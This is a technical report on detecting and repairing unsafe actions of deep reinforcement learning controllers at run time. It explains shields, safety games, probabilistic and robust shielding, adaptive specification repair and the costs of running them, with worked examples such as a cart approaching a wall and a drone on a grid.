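# Detecting and repairing unsafe actions of deep reinforcement learning controllers at run time

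## What a runtime monitor does and what a runtime repair does

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller learns through a neural network, and researchers have applied such networks to cars, drones, robot arms and power grids. A trained network can still choose a dangerous action in use, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes safety as a central challenge for real-world use. One answer is to leave the network unchanged and add a component that checks its actions while the system runs and changes the dangerous ones. A method can also do just one of these two jobs.

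### The control loop and the safety specification

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the system's state, $s_t$. The policy, a trained network $\pi$, maps that state to an action $a_t$. Actuators carry out the action, the system moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for correcting the actions of robot controllers, gives 60 rounds a second as a typical rate. That leaves 16.67 milliseconds per round for the policy and any safety check together.

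The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, or the probability density if states are continuous. The function $r$ gives the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so $s$ has to include anything that affects the future. For a cart on a track, position and speed may be enough. If the brakes can overheat, the state also has to include their temperature, or the designer has to assume the worst temperature in every state.

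A safety specification, separate from the tuple, defines harm. In its simplest form, it is a set $S_s$ of states in which every safety requirement holds. Requirements can also cover several time steps. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, give the example that whenever one signal rises, another must rise within five time steps.

A violation is a breach of the specification. An unsafe action is one after which a violation can no longer be ruled out, even if none has happened yet. This is close to the definition in a later article led by Könighofer, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where an action is safe only if the agent can keep avoiding violations whatever the environment does next. Terms vary between papers. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) calls a state "unsafe" if the violation, such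 as a collision, has already happened, and calls a run that contains such a state an "unsafe episode". The shielding article calls a state "dangerous" if no violation has happened yet but the environment can force one. Runtime protection has to act before the system enters a dangerous state, and a detector that learns only from collisions has to infer where those states begin.

### Why training and testing leave unsafe actions behind

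Training maximises the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards averaged over possible outcomes, so a policy can score well even if it occasionally does very badly. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a small example from the 1990s comparing a risky policy with a steady one. The expected return is $311 + 2\gamma$ for the risky policy and $310 + 2\gamma$ for the steady one, so ordinary training would select the risky policy. In the worst case, the risky policy's return falls to $44 + 2\gamma$, while the steady policy's is still $310 + 2\gamma$.

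A designer can penalize crashes in the reward, and most work on safe reinforcement learning takes a similar approach. The network then trades this penalty off against the other terms in the reward. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the designer may overlook an important detail, and that the network may meet states unlike those it trained on or learn a different goal from the intended one. In their benchmark, unguarded controllers continued to violate the safety specification after training had converged.

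Testing catches some of this. How much it catches depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose a controller completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Twenty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and fifty with a rate as high as 5.8%. By the same formula, showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 runs without a failure. A run of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial, and the bound applies only under the test conditions.

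Searching for failures works better than waiting for them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard evaluation is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to predict the configurations in which a finished agent will fail, then uses the predictions to guide a search algorithm. Its experimenters re-ran the configurations with the final agent, counted only novel failures, and still found some. Retraining on the failures is the obvious next step, but there is no guarantee that new ones will stop appearing. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes earlier work in which researchers could always generate new adversarial inputs, however many they had already added to the training data.

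Formal verification of the network could in principle establish before deployment whether the controller can take unsafe actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that the problem is NP-complete and requires a lot of computation. They also point out that engineers often train these controllers in simulators and deploy them where the dynamics change over time, and a proof based on the simulator gives little assurance once the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones.

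### Two tasks

Wang and colleagues divide the runtime problem into detecting unsafe actions and repairing them. Detection means deciding, while the system runs, whether a proposed action or the current course is unsafe. Action repair means changing the action before the actuators execute it, without changing the policy. In policy repair, an engineer instead changes the network's weights so that it stops proposing the unsafe action, which requires access to the weights and usually more training.

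A detector can raise a false alarm, flagging a safe action or episode as unsafe, or miss a violation, letting an unsafe one pass. These errors are rarely equally serious. For example, a false alarm makes a car brake unnecessarily, while a missed violation may let it hit a wall.

A component that only detects is a monitor, and its value depends on what happens after the alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues propose a monitor and leave the response to other mechanisms, such as handing control to a human driver or triggering automatic emergency brakes. Gao and colleagues point out that detection alone cannot prevent harm unless someone or something can intervene in time. Könighofer and colleagues note that classical runtime enforcement, an older technique from software engineering, changes a program's behaviour only when the observed trace is about to break the specification, which may be too late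 when the program moves a physical object. The enforcers in their 2022 survey look ahead, and they correct as well as detect. Researchers disagree about whether detection and correction belong in one component or in two.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues supply a compact notation for the ways of changing an action. It starts from a verdict function,

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ is verified safe,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

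To compute the verdict, the safety component typically computes a set containing every state the action could lead to. It then checks that each of these states satisfies the specification and has at least one verified action. If the system starts in a state with a verified action, the second condition ensures by induction that a verified action will always be available.

$A_\varphi(s)$ is the set of actions that $\varphi$ verifies in state $s$. It may exclude some safe actions, because the calculation overestimates the set of states the system could reach. In this framework, $\varphi$ can therefore raise false alarms, but it never misses a violation as long as the model covers everything the real system can do. If a neural network estimates $\varphi$ from data, both false alarms and missed violations can occur.

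Replacement puts a known safe action in place of an unsafe one:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1, \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The replacement function $\psi$ takes only the state as input, so the substitute action does not depend on the action the policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues found two common choices for $\psi$ in the literature. It can draw a random action from $A_\varphi(s)$ or call a failsafe controller, such as one that always brakes fully.

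Projection keeps as close to the policy's wish as safety allows. It executes

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1,$$

which presupposes a sensible distance between actions. For accelerations or steering angles that is easy. For a menu such as "land", "hover", "return to base" it may not exist.

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a finite menu, the policy's probabilities for the remaining actions are scaled up so that they sum to one:

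$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

The shielding literature uses its own names for the same arrangements. A "post-shield" sits between the policy and the environment and replaces unsafe actions, and a "pre-shield" gives the policy a list of safe actions.

The three schemes place different requirements on $\varphi$. Replacement with a failsafe controller needs one verdict per step, so the computation does not grow with the number of actions. Masking needs a verdict on every available action. Projection needs the safe set in a form that an optimiser can handle, and Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors sometimes left their optimiser without a solution, so they needed a fallback. Masking also makes detection and repair harder to separate, because the policy never proposes an unsafe action and there is no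 single moment of detection to record.

### A cart and a wall

A cart is 10 m from a wall and rolls towards it at 6 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and its controller picks a new acceleration every 0.5 s. The specification is that the cart must not crash into the wall. Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2 \cdot 2) = v^2/4$ metres, so the cart can still avoid a crash as long as it has at least that distance left. At the start, it needs 9 m to stop and has 10 m.

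The policy proposes +1 m/s². Half a second later the cart would be moving at 6.5 m/s and would have covered $6 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 \cdot 0.5^2 = 3.125$ m, leaving 6.875 m to the wall. Its stopping distance would then be $6.5^2/4 = 10.56$ m, so even with full braking from that moment on, it would hit the wall about 1.3 seconds later at roughly 3.8 m/s. A monitor that checked only for contact within the next step would pass the action, because the cart does not reach the wall during that step.

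For a general acceleration $a$, the speed after one step is $6 + 0.5a$ and the distance left is $7 - 0.125a$. The safety condition reduces to $a^2 + 26a + 32 \le 0$. Within the cart's range, this holds for accelerations between −2 and about −1.295 m/s².

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Stopping distance (m) | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6.50 | 6.875 | 10.563 | 0 |
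| −1 | 5.50 | 7.125 | 7.563 | 0 |
| −1.30 | 5.35 | 7.163 | 7.156 | 1 |
| −2 | 5.00 | 7.250 | 6.250 | 1 |

Replacement with a full-braking controller gives −2. Projection gives about −1.30, the mildest braking that is still safe. A mask over the menu {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} removes every action except −2, so the policy brakes fully, however little probability it had given that action. The braking is this hard partly because the menu is coarse, and a menu with half-steps would also have kept −1.5.

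Projection lets the cart keep more of its speed, but leaves it with almost no distance to spare, so full braking is the only safe action at the next step. After the replacement, the cart still has a metre to spare, and any braking harder than about 1.15 m/s² is safe. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their experiments that projecting onto the border of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row reduced the choice very quickly.

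The example also shows that safety depends on the accuracy of the model. Suppose the brakes have worn and manage only 1.8 m/s², while $\varphi$ still assumes 2. The projected action leaves 7.16 m, but the cart now needs 7.95 m to stop, so it crashes although the verdict was "safe". The order to brake at 2, which the worn brakes carry out as 1.8, stops the cart exactly at the wall. An engineer could build 1.8 into $\varphi$ from the start, but the verified range would then shrink to accelerations between −2 and −1.8. While the brakes still manage 2 m/s², every request between −1.8 and −1.30 would trigger a false alarm.

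### How the surveys divide the field

In 2015, García and Fernández classified safe reinforcement learning methods by what they change in the learning process. Some methods change the objective, for instance by maximising the worst-case return or by adding constraints. Others keep the objective and change how the agent explores, through prior knowledge, demonstrations, advice from a teacher or a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that the two groups overlap, since a new objective also changes exploration. A larger limitation for this report is that their classification has no category for methods that guard a policy after training.

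The survey does describe replacement, though not by that name, under teacher advice. In one line of work from 2011 to 2013, the learner checks each action with a function $safe(s,a)$ and, if the check fails, takes the teacher's action, which the method assumes to be safe. García and Fernández list two drawbacks, both of which remain: it is difficult to write down the forbidden states correctly, and the method needs at least a partial model of the system. They also describe their own earlier detector, which measured how far the current state was from states the agent already knew and called the teacher when that distance passed a fixed threshold. They noted that waiting for the threshold might be too late, so a later version gradually raised the probability of calling the teacher.

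*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names three categories of safe reinforcement learning methods: shaping the reward, adding a cost function as a constraint, and shielding, which blocks unsafe actions at run time. This gives runtime intervention its own category but ties it to formal guarantees, because a shield in this sense is built from a specification and a model of the environment. None of the three categories covers a learned component that corrects actions without proof, or a monitor that only raises an alarm.

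Krasowski and colleagues classify methods first by the strength of their guarantees. Soft constraints are part of the training objective and guarantee nothing. Probabilistic methods bound or estimate the risk, but occasionally allow an unsafe action. Methods with hard guarantees exclude all violations, provided that the model holds. Only these methods are further divided into replacement, projection and masking. The database search returned 620 papers, which they screened by title and abstract. They examined 160 closely and kept 47.

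That restriction excludes from the 47 any method in which $\varphi$ is a neural network's guess, even though the definitions of replacement and projection work just as well for such methods. It also excludes methods that only verify a policy after training. The search terms narrowed the field further, since a paper's title had to contain "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". *MORTAR* appeared later, but its full title, which includes "runtime action repair" and "AI-enabled cyber-physical systems", would not have matched.

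Gao and colleagues, writing in 2026 about robots, come closer to an operator's view. They separate protection during learning and planning from monitoring and intervention during execution, and they want anyone who makes a safety claim to state who or what has the authority to modify, reject or replace an action. They do not sort interventions by how each one changes the action.

Zolfagharian and colleagues classify monitors by the access they need. A white-box monitor needs the network's architecture and weights, the reward function and the training data. A grey-box monitor needs the controller's inputs and outputs and the training data. A black-box monitor needs only observed behaviour. This may be the most practical distinction for a safety engineer who has bought a controller from a supplier, but it covers only access to the controller and ignores the information a method needs about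 the environment. A shield reads only states and actions, so it would count as black-box alongside *SMARLA*, although it also needs a model of the environment, which *SMARLA* does not. Their definition of black-box is also broad, because it allows access to the controller's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward for each available action. Controllers trained by Q-learning compute these values, but many controllers for continuous actions output only an action.

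## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A shield needs a model of the environment, and its safety guarantee comes from that model. Before the controller is deployed, a program uses the model and the safety specification to compute which actions are provably safe in each state. At run time, the shield allows only those actions.

The idea comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. Supporters of this approach distrust good test results. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 networks to steer an agent past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and selected the five best. None of the five crashed in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found inputs on which each would behave unsafely. In further runs, the five networks had collision rates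 between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield and no collisions with one.

A shield does not use the network's weights, so one proof covers every policy, including a partly trained one. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without redoing the safety analysis.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces shielding back to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues treated building the supervisor as a synthesis problem, in which a program computes the supervisor from a specification written in logic. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2018, to protect the agent both during and after training. These shields usually come from solving a game between the controller and its environment.

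### The safety game

In each state $s$, the controller picks an action $a$, and the environment may then pick any next state that $a$ can lead to, regardless of its probability. The controller loses if the system ever enters $U$, the set of states that violate the specification.

Solving the game means working backwards from $U$:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a, \text{ some } s' \in D_k \text{ has } T(s,a,s') > 0 \,\}.$$

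Each round adds to $D_k$ the states from which the environment can force the system into $D_k$ in one move, whichever action the controller picks. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action if every state it can lead to lies in that region. Every state in the winning region has at least one such action, since otherwise the calculation would have added it to $D_k$.

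*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the method with a delivery drone in wind. The smaller grid used here has columns 1 to 4 and rows A to D, with row A at the bottom. A building fills column 4 in rows A to C. Row D is open air, where the flight ends safely. The drone can fly one cell north (N) or one cell east (E), but a gust from the southwest can turn either move into a diagonal one.

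- **Start:** $D_0$ contains the building cells 4A, 4B and 4C.
- **Round 1** adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, flying north can end in 4C, and flying east always hits the building. The same holds one row lower for 3A. Cell 3C stays out, because flying north from there leads to 3D or 4D.
- **Round 2** adds 2A. Flying north can end in 3B, and flying east ends in 3A or 3B.
- **Round 3** adds nothing.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
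|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | open air | open air | open air | open air |
| C | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| B | N, E | N | none | building |
| A | N | none | none | building |

The table shows the actions the shield allows in each cell. A drone in 2A cannot reach the building in its next move, but the safety game rules out that cell because two gusts in a row could leave the drone with no escape.

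The calculation takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous. Six quantities with 100 possible values each give $10^{12}$ states. A specification that spans several time steps multiplies this number, because the state must then include the elapsed time. The shielding article reports that current methods handle environments with billions of states. Leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, reduces the number of states.

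Könighofer and colleagues describe two further ways to limit the computation needed to build a shield. One is to look only a bounded number of steps ahead, which is how Giacobbe and colleagues built shields for 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games. The other is to compute the shield while the system runs, covering only the states that the system could reach in the next few steps. Its computing time has no upper limit, so this method suits systems that can wait for an answer, but not a car at speed.

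### Listing safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

If the policy selects east for the drone in 2B, a post-shield replaces that action with north. A pre-shield would have let the policy choose only north. For a trained controller from a supplier, a post-shield is easier to use because it works with any policy. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Such versions exist for common methods, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

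A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. Besides a fixed action such as braking, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists the action with the lowest risk and the safe action with the highest Q-value. Choosing by Q-value changes the learned behaviour least, but it requires access to the Q-values.

If the controller is still learning, overrides can slow exploration and credit the wrong action. In the drone example, a naive set-up would record the reward for flying north as if the drone had flown east. The shielding article recommends assigning the reward to the action the drone carried out. It also notes that a learning algorithm that converges without a shield still converges with one, as long as the shield does not change over time.

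### Accepting a small risk

The safety game treats a gust that blows once a year like one that blows every minute. In many systems that leaves no safe action at all, because any sensor or actuator can fail. A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities and asks how likely a violation is if the controller behaves as safely as possible from then on. For a horizon of $h$ steps, let $x_h(s)$ be the least possible probability of reaching $U$ from $s$. Then $x_h(s) = 1$ for states in $U$, $x_0(s) = 0$ for all others, and otherwise

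$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum for an action is the risk of that action. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The calculation takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The horizon is usually finite, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because even a very rare failure becomes certain if the system runs forever.

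Suppose a gust strikes the drone on 10% of its moves. Every flight on the grid ends within five moves, so $h = 5$ covers the whole flight. In 3B, the safest action is to fly north, with a risk of 10%. In 2A, flying north leads to 2B with probability 0.9 and to 3B with probability 0.1. The drone can avoid all further risk from 2B, so the risk of flying north from 2A is $0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 1\%$. With a threshold of 5%, the shield accepts 2A, which the safety game had ruled out. It still blocks flying east from 2B, because that action has a risk of 9%. In 3B, no action meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, such as the least risky action or an emergency landing.

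The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over several decisions can exceed it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a safe action A and a risky action B, where the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 10%. The shield allows B at the first step because the controller could choose A from then on, and it allows B at each later step for the same reason. If each B carries a 10% risk, a controller that always chooses B has a violation within four steps with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$. The article accepts this drawback. The alternative is to track past risks, which tends to make shields conservative and hard to compute, and which restricts a controller because of earlier risks that did not lead to a violation.

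### Why a probabilistic shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) investigates how far a shield can avoid that drawback. It begins with δ-shields, which allow an action if its risk multiplied by $\delta$ is no greater than the lowest risk available in the same state. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk.

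Their example amounts to a journey in three stages. In each of the first two, the controller can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster or a detour with none. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. The lowest risk is thus 10% at every stage, and a single shortcut raises it to $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 19\%$. That is less than double, so the δ-shield allows the shortcut in both of the first two stages. A controller that takes both has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. If the limit for the whole journey is 20%, only one shortcut is acceptable, but the δ-shield allows the second because it does not count the risk already taken in the first.

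A shield that remembers the history can solve this example. Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. They consider two properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the shield guards, the probability of reaching a bad state stays at or below a limit $\nu$.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** if a policy already meets the limit by itself, the shield never changes its choices.

The classical shield has both for $\nu = 0$, but for every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield does.

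In the proof, $\nu = 0.5$ and a coin toss puts the system in the left or right room. Each room offers a careful action, which is always safe, and a reckless one, which always leads to the bad state.

| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reckless | careful | 0.5 |
| 2 | careful | reckless | 0.5 |
| 3 | reckless | reckless | 1 |

Policies 1 and 2 meet the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must not change them. It therefore allows the reckless action in the left room for policy 1 and in the right room for policy 2. In the left room, policy 3 has the same history as policy 1 and chooses the same action, so the shield must allow it too. The same is true of policies 3 and 2 in the right room. The shield therefore leaves policy 3 unchanged, and policy 3 reaches the bad state with certainty. For other values of $\nu$, Heck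 and colleagues adjust the probabilities by adding another random step at the start.

The limit concerns every way the run could have gone, but the shield observes only one, so it has to assume something about the others. A better model or more computing power would not remove this problem.

An **optimistic shield** assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the other branches. It adds up the extra risk that the policy has taken so far:

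$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\,\bigr].$$

Here $V_{\min}(s)$ is the least possible probability of reaching a bad state from $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ is the same probability after the policy's choice $d$, which may be a random mixture of actions. The term $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. The shield allows choices until the sum exceeds $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can fail to block an unsafe one.

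A **pessimistic shield** assumes that the policy behaves as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It allows a risky choice only after the policy has been sufficiently cautious relative to the most dangerous choices it could have made. The shield always stays within the limit, but it may block safe policies.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields can disagree about the same choice. Suppose the limit is again 20%, and a policy picks the shortcut or the detour with equal probability in the first stage of the journey. The optimistic shield allows this choice because it adds 4.5 percentage points of risk, which is below the 10 permitted. Measured against the worst policy, the choice gains 4.05 points of safety. The pessimistic shield requires a gain of at least 7.1, so it blocks the choice.

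A **saturated shield** is safe and cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the two-room example, such a shield could allow the reckless action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right. Every value of $p$ gives a different saturated shield, and none allows everything that another does. Someone therefore has to decide which safe policies the shield will block.

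Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a complete saturated shield, but they can approach one with recorded data. They start with the classical shield and consider the recorded choices one at a time. They add a choice, together with the history that led to it, if even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would meet the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful one would have needed. The offline version works from a log. The online version updates the shield between episodes, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating during an episode would break the guarantee, even though each shield in the sequence is safe.

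The experiments covered several kinds of agent and four models with up to 87,000 states. Each pair in the table below gives the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of actions the shield allowed, both in percent. A greedy agent pursues reward and ignores safety. The additive δ-shield lets risk increase by a fixed amount instead of a fixed factor, and the memoryless shield is an offline version that ignores the history.

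| Task and agent | Limit | No shield | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 5 | 47.9 | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / 100 | 4.7 / 83.9 | 5.0 / 84.8 | 4.4 / 84.4 |
| Smaller drone grid, greedy | 20 | 24.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 | 5.4 / 23.9 |
| Larger drone grid, greedy | 20 | 91.2 | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 19.7 / 73.3 | 20.0 / 74.3 | 0 / 16.0 |
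| Smaller drone grid, random | 20 | 96.2 | 0 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 83.9 | 0 / 72.2 | 0 / 72.2 | 2.7 / 81.2 |

In the first two rows, the additive δ-shield did not restrict the greedy agent at all and exceeded the limit. On the larger grid, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than any of the safe shields, but its design did not guarantee that result. The original δ-shield was no more permissive than the classical one on any model. All four models had a completely safe policy, so the minimum risk was zero, and so was the shield's threshold, which is a multiple of that minimum. The pessimistic shield was also overly conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

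The offline and online shields do best for the greedy agents. For the random agent in the last row, they do no better than the classical shield, probably because random behaviour rarely repeats a history. Ignoring the history helps with this agent because a single addition then covers every visit to the same state.

On the slowest model, the online shield answered about 700 queries a second, which would be fast enough for a control loop that runs 60 times a second. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. However, permissiveness is an indirect measure, and the table does not show how well the agents did their tasks.

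### When the model is unknown

The main objection to shielding is that all of these results assume the engineer knows the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption seldom holds in practice. In the earlier cart example, the brakes were worn, so a verdict that was correct for the model was wrong for the cart.

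They respond by estimating the probabilities from samples and including the uncertainty in the proof. They try every action in every state many times and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each transition. These intervals define a robust Markov decision process, which contains a range of possible models. The shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities within the intervals. The guarantee holds for the real system if the intervals contain the true values, which they do with 95% confidence in the experiments.

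The intervals narrow as the number of samples grows. Suppose that a model has 1,000 possible transitions and that one of them never occurs in the data. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, the upper limit on that transition's probability is 65% after 10 samples and about 0.05% after 20,000. Samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible, so the engineer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for any that do.

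Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows only safe policies and, when computed exactly, allows every policy that is safe for the whole range of models. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because this shield receives more information. At each step, the policy has to supply an action and a "violation budget" for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected budget after the step, under the worst probabilities, is no larger than the current one. In the example with two rooms, policy 1 would assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, an average of 0.5. Policy 3 would need 1 for both, so the shield would reject it. Because the policy has to produce these budgets, an engineer cannot simply put such a shield around a finished controller that outputs only actions.

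The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields kept to the required safety level. Agents with shields built from point estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed that level when the number of samples was small or moderate. With few samples, the intervals in one Pacman variant were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement, and elsewhere the agents with robust shields earned less than they could have. As the number of samples grew, their rewards came close to those with a known model.

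Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence here than the test. The method also needs a simulator in which it can try every action from every state. It works even if nobody has written down the simulator's probabilities, but it does not correct for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safe set from data for systems with continuous states. The method uses one dataset to propose a larger safe set and fresh data to certify it, because the guarantee does not hold for a set chosen with the same data. It still needs an initial safe set and a known list of features that describe how the system behaves.

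### When an assumption fails during use

More samples do not help if the environment changes after deployment. Georgescu and colleagues make the shield's assumptions explicit and revise them when observations contradict them. They write the specification in GR(1), a restricted temporal logic. A GR(1) specification requires the system to satisfy certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. Because of the restriction, synthesis takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

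One test case is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements contradict each other, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

A separate component checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it pauses the controller and starts a repair:

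1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still satisfy all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it cannot, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well, and the tool computes a new shield.

In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping at high water only if there is no methane. The repair changes the rules the shield checks actions against, without changing the policy's weights or directly changing the action.

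Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumptions and tested them in conditions that violated one of those assumptions. In the mine, a fixed shield with both guarantees complied fully during training but failed every test. The adaptive shield complied fully in both training and testing, with a similar reward (−765, against −747 for the fixed shield). A fixed controller that followed the repaired specification also complied, but earned only −1,018. In the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The fixed shield's success rate fell to zero, while the adaptive shield's stayed at 100% with a reward of 58.8. Constrained policy optimization, which limits risk during training instead of intervening at run time, also kept the submarine safe, but earned a reward of 20.

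These success rates refer to the repaired guarantees. In the mine, the repaired shield lets the water rise for as long as the methane lasts. This may be the best guarantee possible, but it is weaker than the original, and a program makes the change without an engineer's approval. The repair also begins only after the assumption has failed, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the original guarantees may no longer hold by then. Searching for new rules causes a delay that is acceptable for a pump but may not be for a drone in flight. The search could also become slow for large specifications or frequent repairs, and the method needs a finite set of discrete states.

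### Running cost and software

Even with a good model, a shield can be slow to run. Corsi and colleagues built shields that had to check 1,000 logical formulas at each step. In the obstacle world, this made episodes 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore looked for the situations in which the network needs no supervision.

The method first divides the network's possible inputs into regions, using random samples to estimate where the network behaves safely. A verification tool then tries to prove that each apparently safe region is safe. This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions. Checking them all at every step would have used up much of the time saved by running the shield selectively, so a clustering step merged them into fewer, larger ones. Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions, which only makes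 the shield run more often than necessary. At run time, the shield is active only in the unsafe regions.

In the obstacle world, the shield was then active for 29–45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to 13–22 times. In a robot navigation task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times, but Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification for the robot, so that result has only a statistical guarantee. For the obstacle world, verification took 1.4–2.3 hours per network. The approach also loses some of the independence that makes shields attractive, because it needs access to the network's weights and engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain the network.

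Software is another obstacle. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Tempest is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, and engineers previously had to read its output and connect it to their learning software by hand. The article introduces TempestPy, a library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, in advance, then applies the shield as a mask or an override. It can also treat other agents as opponents, as in the safety game. For a set of grid worlds, a companion library writes the model automatically.

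In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each tile. Agents with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

The article says that the shield provably enforces the threshold. This is true of single decisions, because TempestPy judges each action by the risk that remains if everything afterwards goes as safely as possible. If the threshold is above zero, the risks can still add up over a run, as in the example of the repeated action B. Tempest also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Outside the prepared grid worlds, engineers have to write the model and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If that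 function contains a mistake, the shield applies a correct proof to the wrong state.

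## Safety filters that project an action or hand over to a backup controller

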